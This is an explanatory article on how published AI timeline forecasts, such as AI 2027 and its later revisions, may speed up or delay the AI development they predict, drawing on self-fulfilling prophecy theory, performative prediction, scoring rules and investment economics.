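# How Forecasts of AI Timelines Affect the Development They Predict

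## What does it mean for an AI timeline to affect itself?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Some forecasters name a single date, and others spread probabilities over many. The milestone is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, though definitions vary. A short timeline puts the milestone within a few years, and a long one puts it a decade or more away.

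Publishing an AI timeline can change the date it predicts. Scholars call a forecast's effect on its own outcome a feedback effect, performativity or reflexivity. Technology company directors who expect AGI in three years have reason to order chips and power supply now, because a late start could leave them behind a rival. Directors who expect it in thirty years can wait for prices to fall. If enough companies spend early, AGI will probably arrive sooner than it otherwise would, and if enough of them wait, it will probably arrive later. A government alarmed by a short timeline may also delay AGI by restricting development.

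*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, says that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may cut investment or breed complacency. It cites Moore's Law as a precedent. The observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate became a schedule that chip firms planned around, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". His testimony is good support for the idea that a forecast can coordinate an industry. The comparison only partly applies to AGI, because chip makers could check every year whether they were still on the curve, whereas AGI forecasters do not agree on what they are forecasting.

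### The four steps of the loop

For a timeline to move its own date, four things have to happen in order:

1. Someone publishes a forecast.
2. Some of the people who encounter it change their beliefs about when the milestone will arrive.
3. Some of those people act differently as a result, by moving money, changing jobs or writing rules.
4. Those actions change the date.

The loop can break at any step after the first. Readers may already have believed the forecast. They may be persuaded by it but have no means to act, or they may act but find that extra money produces little extra progress. Evidence for one step is therefore not evidence for the whole loop, which is easy to forget when a forecast becomes famous.

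One example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, in which AI systems take over first coding and then AI research. According to the Irish Examiner article *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, US vice-president JD Vance appeared to refer to it a month later in an interview about competition with China. If he did, it had reached a very powerful reader, but it is unclear from the remark whether the scenario changed his beliefs or any policy.

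### Who publishes timelines and who acts on them

The heads of AI companies publish some of the shortest timelines. When *AI 2027* came out, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026, some leaders of the top laboratories expected it in one to four years. Prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, and models that extrapolate from computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, taken in 2023, the median forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. The same researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years later, so a forecast date is hard to interpret unless its milestone is also given.

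Two further groups are specialist forecasting organisations and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-range questions. Sarma and colleagues point out that superforecasters know how to forecast but lack technical expertise, while AI researchers have the opposite problem, and that nobody has an empirical basis for deciding which skill matters more here.

The people who act on timelines are company boards, investors, legislators, and researchers and students choosing what to work on. Company heads belong to both camps, which makes their dates hard to interpret. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company had an "internal goal" of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and added that it might totally fail. A date of that kind is partly a prediction and partly an instruction to staff. Anthropic's published expectation of AGI by early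 2027 raises another difficulty. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an outside researcher's commentary, notes that some of the company's wording sounds like a probability above 50% and some does not, so a reader who wanted to defer to Anthropic would not know how far to go. (The researcher expected the prediction to prove clearly false by the middle of 2027, but wrote before the evidence of faster progress that emerged in late 2026.)

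*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) takes a harsher view. It argues that talk of AGI keeps capital flowing because its promises are too vague and distant to check, while hype creates a fear of missing out and the impression that time to invest is running out. This gives a plausible motive for publishing a short timeline and a plausible route to the third step of the loop. However, the argument is based on public statements by AGI's promoters. The paper does not measure what investors did after hearing them, so it does not establish how much money moved as a result.

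### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert Merton supplied the standard term, "self-fulfilling prophecy", for a false belief that prompts behaviour which then makes it true. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) imagines a sound bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings, which frightens others into joining them. No bank holds enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the withdrawals make the rumour true.

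He contrasts it with astronomy, where predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. Similarly, a forecast of rain may change how many people carry umbrellas, but it cannot change whether it rains. AI timelines are closer to the bank, since they largely describe what people will decide to do.

In a footnote, Merton calls the opposite case a "suicidal prophecy", a prediction that changes behaviour so that the predicted event fails to occur. The more common term now is a self-defeating forecast, and the obvious example is a warning that people heed. A short AI timeline could be self-fulfilling, if it attracts money that speeds up the work, or self-defeating, if it frightens governments into stopping the work. Both effects can occur at once, with investors speeding up development while regulators slow it, so one cannot tell from the forecast alone which effect will be larger.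 A long timeline can also be self-fulfilling if funders read it and leave the field.

Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the outset. This is difficult to apply to AI, because it is hard to say what the "true" date of AGI would be apart from what people believe and do about it. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011), a chapter in a handbook of sociology, requires only that the belief be false or arbitrary, where arbitrary means that a different belief would have produced a different reality. It also states a condition that Merton left implicit, that at least some participants must mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. Moore's Law arguably fails that condition, because Moore understood what was happening, and so does a target date that a laboratory head sets in order to meet it. Both still count as self-fulfilling in ordinary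 usage, and the feedback effect still occurs when everyone is aware of it.

Biggs also gives a reason why people act on a forecast they half believe. A depositor who withdraws savings from a sound bank loses very little, while one who leaves them in a failing bank may lose everything, and waiting for better information raises that risk. It is therefore rational to act on a rumour that the bank is failing, even for someone who doubts it. An executive who thinks a three-year timeline is probably wrong may reason the same way about a rival who takes it seriously.

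### The problem of a common cause

AI timelines can shorten as spending rises without either influencing the other. For example, when a laboratory releases a much better model, forecasters may shorten their timelines, and investors who have tried the model may put in more money. Forecasts and spending would then be closely correlated, but the correlation would not show whether the forecasts affected the spending.

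When a teacher expects a pupil to do well and the pupil does, the expectation may have led to better teaching, or the teacher may simply have noticed that the pupil was able. The two cases look identical to the people involved, and Biggs treats telling them apart as the central difficulty in the subject.

Biggs reviews the historical research on American banks and finds scant evidence that runs, Merton's own example, often destroyed solvent ones. The banks that failed in the 1930s, including those caught in the Chicago panic of 1932, had been weaker beforehand than those that survived, so the frightened depositors were mostly responding to real weakness. In the panic of 1893, however, runs seem to have forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time before reopening. A forecast might similarly change when an AI investment happens without changing whether it does.

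Money also influences AI forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes its shortened timelines partly to the success of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. In August 2026 the same three forecasters made revenue the basis of one of their three methods for estimating when AI will automate coding. Sarma and colleagues list capital investment among the most robust signals of where timelines are heading. These are reasonable practices, but they mean that an investor encouraged by a shortened timeline may partly be responding to the effect of other investors' money.

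A forecast affects an action if, without the forecast, the action would not have happened or would have happened differently. Testing this means comparing the actual world with one that has the same models, test results and revenues, but in which nobody published the date or somebody published a different one. The effect can be a matter of degree, since a company might otherwise have built the same data centre a year later, or a smaller one.

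In some fields researchers can run that comparison. Biggs describes an experiment in which Salganik and Watts misled visitors to a music website about which songs were popular. The false rankings strongly affected what people downloaded, yet over time the very best songs climbed back up the rankings. The experiment could separate the effects of belief and quality because the researchers manipulated only what visitors believed. Nobody can rerun 2025 without *AI 2027*, so researchers studying timelines have to rely on weaker evidence: the order of events, records of the reasons people gave when they made decisions, comparisons between people who saw a forecast and people who did not, and episodes in which the published date changed while the technology did not.

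### How one group's dates moved

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has published its dates often enough to show how far a timeline can move in nineteen months. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. They have forecast several milestones, and much confusion comes from treating these as one:

- A superhuman coder can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* set the speed at thirty times that engineer's.
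- An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. One of the authors calls this a somewhat weaker milestone than the superhuman coder, in a reply to a reader of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.
- A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI.
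- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group uses this as its definition of AGI.

The year in the scenario's title was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at 50%, were later because their forecasts had a long tail of late dates. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the co-authors, explains that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. The post suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the authors had tried to depict what they thought most likely on the big questions, but he left open whether that meant the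 median or the mode for timing. At least one early critic, quoted in *Comments on AI 2027*, found the title very odd for that reason.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | median 2028 | median 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | median December 2030 | median January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | median late 2029 | median early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | median mid-2028 | median mid-2030 |
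| August 2026 | Automated coder | median November 2027 | median January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The forecasters' timelines lengthened during 2025 because they revised their models and progress was a little slower than they had expected. Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. The Irish Examiner's article, which also ran in the Guardian, reported that the date for autonomous coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that this compares an old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings. The error matters for the loop because readers respond to the date they see, which may not be the one the forecaster holds. It is also a small example of the useful kind of episode, where the apparent date moved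 further than the evidence did.

The dates then moved earlier again, partly because of measurement and partly because of judgement. In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues cited the "time horizon" measured by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete. They had thought it was doubling every five and a half months, but Kokotajlo now estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. More cautious forecasters who had worked on the original timelines changed their dates less. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved its date for a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

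August's revision was small for Lifland and somewhat larger for Kokotajlo. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also stated that their dates were conditional on development going as fast as technically feasible. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then saw a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive during 2027, and put the chance of a top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The largest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past.

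That last revision shows why the counterfactual test has to specify whose action is in question. METR's evidence came from inside Anthropic, whose managers had little need for outside forecasters to know how fast their own research was going. If the company spends more in 2027, the forecast is unlikely to be the cause. Legislators, students and smaller investors may get such evidence mainly from published timelines, so a feedback effect seems more likely among them.

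The November forecast was also meant to influence AI development. It assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the same post called for one, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments took that advice and the superhuman AI researcher did not arrive until 2031, the forecast would not have been wrong, because it was conditional on nobody slowing down.

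## Can a forecast that changes its own outcome still be right?

Many readers want a date that already accounts for how people will respond to it, rather than a conditional forecast. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasters could not supply such predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of later research, summarises his reasoning that a forecast with enough authority and reach causes economic activity, which changes the outcome and invalidates the forecast.

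Farmers who read that wheat will be scarce next year may plant more of it, and then it is not scarce. If a forecaster anticipates this and predicts plenty instead, the farmers have no reason to plant more, and wheat is scarce after all. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Professor Moriarty by train, where each man's choice of station depends on which one he thinks the other will choose.

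### The 1954 answer

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because nobody else hears them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could alter events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind. All three concluded that a correct public prediction is possible in principle.

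Their argument uses a response function, which gives the outcome R(F) that would follow if someone published the forecast F. A published forecast comes true if R(F) = F, and such a forecast is called a fixed point. The theorem is that at least one fixed point exists if the outcome has upper and lower limits and the response function is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

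Simon's version can be drawn as a square graph, with the forecast vote share on the horizontal axis and the actual share on the vertical axis, both running from 0 to 100%. The result equals the forecast at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve from the left edge to the right edge shows the result that would follow each forecast. Because the diagonal runs from corner to corner, the curve cannot start below it or end above it. If the curve has no breaks, it must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point would come true.

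AI timelines do not obviously meet either condition. AGI might never arrive, so the number of years has no upper limit. A forecaster can avoid this problem by instead predicting the chance that AGI arrives before a given year, which must lie between 0 and 100%. Continuity is more doubtful, because laws and budgets often have thresholds. For example, a government might halt development whenever the leading forecast is under ten years. If AGI would take twenty years with the halt and five without it, then any forecast under ten years would be too short and any forecast of ten years or more would be too long, so no single date could be right.

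Even where a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster must know the whole response function, including how far readers will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, weakened the theorem itself. He studied a model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 papers therefore refute the claim that public forecasts must undo themselves, but they do not guarantee that a forecaster can produce a correct AI timeline.

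### A worked example in years

Suppose everyone reads and believes a single forecast that AGI is F years away, and AGI then arrives in R(F) = 6 + 0.4F years. The numbers are illustrative. The work would take 6 years if people expected AGI at once and put in as much effort as they could. The feedback strength, 0.4, is the number of years arrival moves for each year the forecast moves. It is positive here because people spend less when they expect a longer timeline, which delays arrival.

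At the fixed point, F = 6 + 0.4F, so 0.6F = 6 and F = 10. A forecaster who publishes 10 will be right. If the forecaster publishes 4 instead, AGI will arrive in 7.6 years, which is 2.4 years sooner than if they had published 10. The feedback also makes the mistake look smaller, because the forecast misses the actual date by only 3.6 years even though it was 6 years short of the forecast that would have been correct.

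Suppose a technical advance cuts the 6 to 4.8. If forecasters keep predicting 10 years, AGI arrives in 8.8 years, 1.2 years sooner. If they update, their shorter forecast attracts more effort, which justifies an even shorter one. The successive reductions are 1.2 years, 0.48, 0.192 and so on, each 0.4 times the last, and they add up to 2 years. The new fixed point is 4.8 ÷ 0.6 = 8 years.

The feedback multiplies the direct gain by 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. With a feedback strength of 0.1 the multiplier would be only 1.11, and with 0.9 it would be 10. Which strength is closest to the truth for AI depends on how much extra money and people can achieve. Forecasts can both follow technical progress and speed up development, so a single change in timelines can reflect both effects. In this example, progress accounts for 1.2 of the 2 years and the forecasters' response to it for the other 0.8.

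For a self-defeating forecast, the feedback strength is negative. Let R(F) = 15 − 0.5F, perhaps because short timelines alarm governments into restricting development. The fixed point is again 10, but publishing a forecast of 4 years delays AGI to 13 years. The forecaster is wrong by nine years and will look foolish, although the warning may have had the effect they hoped for. Negative feedback also reduces the effect of technical progress on the fixed point. The multiplier is 1/(1 + 0.5), so an advance that would bring AGI forward by 1.2 years if the forecast stayed the same brings the fixed point forward by only 0.8 years.

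### Several dates that would all come true

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Suppose investors commit everything if they expect AGI within six years and very little if they expect it in ten or more. AGI then takes 4 years to arrive for any forecast up to 6 years. As the forecast increases from 6 to 10 years, the arrival time rises linearly from 4 to 12 years, and it remains 12 for longer forecasts. The table compares this "all or nothing" case with the two earlier ones.

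| Published forecast | Self-fulfilling: 6 + 0.4F | Self-defeating: 15 − 0.5F | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7.6 | 13 | **4** |
| 6 years | 8.4 | 12 | 4 |
| 8 years | 9.2 | 11 | **8** |
| 10 years | **10** | **10** | 12 |
| 12 years | 10.8 | 9 | **12** |

The all-or-nothing case has fixed points at 4, 8 and 12, shown in bold. The one at 8 is unstable. A forecaster is unlikely to stay there because the line has a slope of 2 at that point, which doubles every error. If someone publishes 7.5, the outcome shifts to 7. Correcting the forecast to 7 shifts the outcome to 6, and correcting it again shifts the outcome to 4. A forecaster who starts at 8.5 moves to 9, 10 and 12 in the same way.

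Forecasts of 4 and 12 years are both stable, and each would be perfectly accurate if people believed it. Its author could then cite the outcome as proof that the other forecaster had been wrong. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to publish one rather than the other, even though the choice changes the date by eight years. Choosing between them requires asking which future would be better, which is a question about values and policy.

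Merton's bank has the same structure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run, and its readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how the example assumes readers respond to the forecast, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct once published.

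Whether a society has one such outcome or several depends on how people react to one another. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and "hermits", who do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. If a significant share of people are hermits, a forecaster who could predict the outcome privately can also predict it publicly. If nearly everyone is a tracker, the outcome depends only on expectations, so a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if nobody could have predicted the outcome privately. A company that builds data centres because its rivals are building them is a tracker, while one that waits for rivals to make the early mistakes is closer to a hermit. The AI industry surely contains both, and the larger the share of trackers, the more plausible it is that any of several dates would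 prove right if everyone believed the forecast.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers took up the problem because their models often influence the data later used to judge them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded this line of research, gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

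"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two meanings of a good prediction. A stable prediction is the best one available for the world it brings about, so the resulting data give no reason to change it. An optimal prediction has the smallest error of all possible predictions, after counting the effect each would have on the outcome. In the examples above that use years, every fixed point is both stable and optimal because its error is zero. Stable and optimal predictions can differ when the outcome is partly a matter of chance.

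Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Using illustrative numbers in their formula, suppose the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable, because it makes the true chance exactly 75%. But the optimal forecast, the one with the lowest average squared error, is about 83%, even though it raises the true chance only to about 77%. Its error is 0.183, against 0.188 for the stable forecast, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

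Forecasters can achieve a small error in two ways, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. A forecaster learns by studying the world as it is, for instance by measuring trends in computing power, and steers by pushing the world towards a state that is easier to predict. A record of successful predictions does not show which of the two happened. A laboratory head who announces a date and then directs thousands of staff to meet it may have an excellent record without any unusual insight into the technology.

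Repeated updating sometimes leads a forecaster to a stable prediction. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this happens if changing the prediction has a small enough effect on the outcome, relative to how sharply the measure of error rises as a prediction moves away from the best one. For forecasts in years judged by squared error, this condition holds when the feedback strength is between −1 and 1. With R(F) = 6 + 0.4F, a forecaster who starts at 4 and keeps updating would publish 7.6, 9.04 and 9.62, approaching 10. With R(F) = 15 − 0.5F, the forecasts overshoot each time, going from 4 to 13 to 8.5 to 10.75, but also converge on 10. In the example of the government that halts development at a threshold, the forecasts alternate between 5 and 20 indefinitely.

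A stable prediction may still be a bad one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) constructed a case in which the only stable prediction has the largest possible error, and repeated updating leads to it. They compare stability to an echo chamber, where people hear their own ideas confirmed and cannot tell whether those ideas would hold up outside it.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returned to Morgenstern's question and gave a more optimistic, though qualified, answer than the 1954 papers. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Perdomo proved that a forecaster with enough observations can find approximately calibrated predictions for any bounded outcome, however the predictions affect it. This holds even if a small change in the prediction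 makes the outcome jump, because the forecaster may choose at random between predictions.

In the example of the halting government, if the forecaster publishes a figure just under ten years one time in three and exactly ten years otherwise, the average arrival time is ten years, which matches the average forecast. Yet every individual forecast is wrong, either by about ten years in one direction or by five in the other.

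Perdomo gives a starker example, in which an event's true chance is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches randomly between 50% and very slightly more is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of 0.25, about the worst that any forecast could achieve. If the forecaster had published 0% instead, the event would have happened only 1% of the time and the error would have been 0.01. Good calibration is therefore weaker evidence that forecasts are useful if they influence the outcome. It also doesn't show whether the outcome was good for anyone, since a forecaster can be calibrated about a disaster that the forecasts helped to cause.

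### What goes wrong when forecasters earn more for accuracy

Tournaments and some employers reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The quadratic rule, for example, deducts the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Such rules guarantee that honest reporting maximises the expected score only if the forecast cannot influence the event.

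*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a "drift" model in which the true chance of an event moves part of the way towards whatever the forecaster reports. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving within five years is 20% without any influence from the forecast, and the report has a weight of 0.3. A forecaster who reports 60% raises the chance to 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.32, or 32%. The forecast has made AGI within five years more likely, but it is still 28 percentage points too high.

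A forecaster who cares only about the quadratic score would report 0%, rather than 60% or the honest 20%. Reporting 0% lowers the true chance to 14%. The expected penalty is then 0.14, compared with 0.16 for honesty, because an event with a 14% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance. Someone who starts from 80% has the same kind of incentive to report 100%. In this model, rewards for accuracy push forecasters towards false certainty, and their forecasts move the true chance part of the way towards what they report.

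The direction in which forecasters gain by shading their reports depends on how readers respond. Chan also models "reversion", where an extreme forecast makes the outcome less certain, as when a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks assured. Forecasters then gain by shading their reports towards 50%. Chan finds that if forecasters are audited and fined for misreporting, a larger fine brings the report that benefits them most closer to the truth, but the two match only when the true chance is 0, 50 or 100%. A flat fee combined with an audit would remove the incentive to mislead, but the audit has to detect how far the report was from the true probability, which nobody could do for AGI.

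Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem extends beyond Chan's two models. They count a report as honest only if it is a fixed point, meaning that it matches what the forecaster expects after making it. For a wide class of smooth response functions, they prove that the report with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the edge of the range. The best-scoring report can be dishonest in this sense even when only one fixed point exists and the world dampens the forecast's influence.

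The errors can be sizable. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated response functions, the best-scoring report was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The simulations used simple linear response functions, so this figure indicates what is possible but is not an estimate for real forecasters.

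Oesterheld and colleagues found that, for a yes-or-no question, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the rule has to reward accuracy vastly more at some probabilities than at others, so an expert might earn millions for precision near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes, as in an AI timeline that spreads probabilities over many dates.

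In theory, competition between forecasters can remove the incentive to steer the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each of two policies and then picks the one with the better forecast. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. A lone forecaster can gain by claiming that the better policy has only a 20% chance, because the decision-maker then picks the worse policy, whose outcome is easier to predict. Hudson proposes rewarding each forecaster for the margin by which they beat the average of the others. Making the outcome more predictable then helps rivals just as much, so a forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision. The basic proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which nobody does for AGI.

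A prediction market with many small traders can achieve something similar. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such a market settles close to a fixed point, because no trader has enough influence to profit from steering the outcome. If there are several fixed points, the one the market reaches may depend on where it started.

### Many forecasters, distrustful readers and a single event

Most of these models have one forecaster whose influence is known. AI timelines come from many people who disagree by decades, and whether one person's forecast is correct depends on what the others publish. In the example R(F) = 6 + 0.4F, a lone forecaster is right to publish 10 years. If readers instead respond to the average of two forecasts, and one forecaster publishes 4 years, the other has to publish 8.5 to be right, because the average is then 6.25 and AGI arrives in 8.5 years. A careful forecaster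 may therefore have to shorten a timeline because of a rival's forecast that both know is wrong.

The correct forecast also depends on how much readers trust it. Suppose readers had expected AGI in twenty years and move only halfway towards any new forecast. The feedback strength falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the fixed point, the forecast that would come true, rises from 10 years to 12.5. If a forecaster assumed full belief and published 10, AGI would arrive in 12 years. Palacio-Vera notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's model has a different correct prediction for every degree of belief. Few AI forecasters could say how far their readers believe them, and the degree of belief presumably differs between an investor and a legislator.

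AGI will arrive at most once, which is the hardest feature to accommodate. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same prediction has the same effect whenever someone makes it, which is a reasonable approximation for a bank that can refit its model on thousands of new loans. Forecasters of AGI can revise their dates before the event, but by then their earlier forecasts may already have led people to build data centres and train students. Forecasters also have almost no completed cases to learn from, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

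For the same reason, forecasters cannot infer the response function from the outcome. If a forecaster publishes a forecast of 4 years and AGI arrives in 7.6, the response function could be R(F) = 6 + 0.4F, or the forecast could have had no effect and AGI would have arrived in 7.6 years anyway.

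## Why would a shorter timeline make companies spend sooner?

A forecast of a short timeline can be self-fulfilling only if people put more effort into AI when they expect AGI soon, and companies do not automatically do so. Fear of falling behind a rival gives a company a reason to spend early, which economists call pre-emption. But the company also has a reason to wait, because chips will be cheaper next year and its managers will know more about when customers will pay. Economists call this the option value of waiting.

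### The value of waiting

Business schools have long taught that a company should invest in a project if the project's expected income, in today's money, exceeds its cost. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) explains that this rule is wrong when the company cannot get its money back and could invest later instead.

In his example, a factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, a company that builds today expects a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. It loses the first year's sales, but it avoids owning a factory worth less than it cost. The freedom to wait is worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales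 would outweigh that protection, and the company should build at once.

McDonald and Siegel's *The Value of Waiting to Invest* found that, under reasonable assumptions, a company may do best to wait until an investment's benefits are twice its cost. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty*, a standard text on the subject, applies the same reasoning to hiring staff and developing new products.

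AI data centres fit this theory well. Pindyck notes that a steel company can sell an unwanted plant only to other steel companies, which will not pay much for it if demand for steel has fallen. Similarly, if demand for AI disappoints, the most likely buyers of a data centre full of AI chips will also have too many chips. Uncertainty makes waiting more valuable, so the spread of an AI timeline may matter as much as its median. A forecast of "2030, give or take a year" could prompt more building than one of "2030, but perhaps 2045".

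### The value of moving first

Companies cannot always wait, because a competitor may be about to enter a market that has room for only one firm. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) found that when two firms are choosing when to adopt a new technology, the threat of pre-emption makes leading and following equally profitable. If leading were more profitable, each firm would try to move slightly earlier than the other, until the extra cost of moving early had used up the advantage.

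They also found that if the gain from moving first is small enough, both firms can instead adopt late, which is better for both of them. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* describes a two-firm model in which sufficiently volatile demand also leads both firms to wait and then invest together, at the date that is best for society. In theory, then, competition between AI companies can lead to a race to build but does not have to.

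### An example with two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 240, which they share equally if both are ready when the market arrives. Building takes two years. It costs 100 to start now, and the cost falls by 30% a year. The market will arrive in either two years or six.

If the market arrives in two years, a firm that builds now receives 120 and nets 20, assuming its rival has built too, while a firm that waited gets nothing. If the market has not arrived after two years, the firm that waited knows it has until year six. It can start building in year four, when building costs only 24, and net 96, while the firm that built at the start still nets 20.

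Let q be the probability that a firm assigns to early arrival. Building now nets 20 in either case, while waiting nets 96 with probability 1 − q and nothing otherwise. The firm should build now only if 20 > 96(1 − q), which means q must be above about 79%, so only a firm very confident in a short timeline would build now.

With a prize of 400, building now nets 100, and waiting nets 176 if the market arrives late, so the threshold drops to about 43%. For any prize V, the threshold is 76 ÷ (V/2 − 24). Waiting saves 76 whatever the size of the prize, but a firm that waits risks losing more when the prize is larger.

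These thresholds apply if the rival is building. A firm that expects its rival to wait needs less confidence to build, because it would have an early market to itself.

| Prize | Threshold if the rival builds now | Threshold if the rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| 240 | 79% | 35% |
| 400 | 43% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 8% |

A large prize can therefore lead a firm to invest even if its directors have only a modest belief in short timelines. A forecast only has to raise q past the threshold, which it can do without convincing them that early arrival is likely. Raising q from 40% to 50% would lead a firm competing with a builder to start construction if the prize were 400, but not if it were 240.

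The table also implies that when q lies between the two thresholds, one firm's decision to build gives the other a reason to wait, which is the opposite of a race. The model produces a race only if an early lead lasts. If a firm that is ready before its rival takes the whole market, whenever the market arrives, then waiting earns nothing against a rival that builds now. Against a rival that waits, building now nets 140, while waiting nets at most 96. Both firms will therefore build now whatever they believe about the date, and each will net 20, even if both know that the market will arrive late and that each would net 96 if both waited. A published timeline would not affect their spending. Forecasts affect spending most when being early is valuable but a late firm can still catch up.

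The example leaves out a great deal. It has only two arrival dates and two starting dates, and both firms know the prize and how fast costs will fall. It ignores interest, which favours waiting. At 10% a year, a firm facing a rival that builds would lose money by building now for a prize of 240, even if early arrival were certain, and the threshold for a prize of 400 would rise from 43% to 56%. The arrival date is also fixed, whereas AI companies build partly to bring it forward. Finally, the example assumes that a firm that builds too early can afford to wait for the market.

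### Companies that build too early can go bankrupt

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why that last assumption may fail. He had a hunch that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years. Patel asked why, then, Anthropic was not buying as much computing power as it could. Fortune (2026) also described Anthropic's spending plans as cautious compared with those of the largest data-centre operators.

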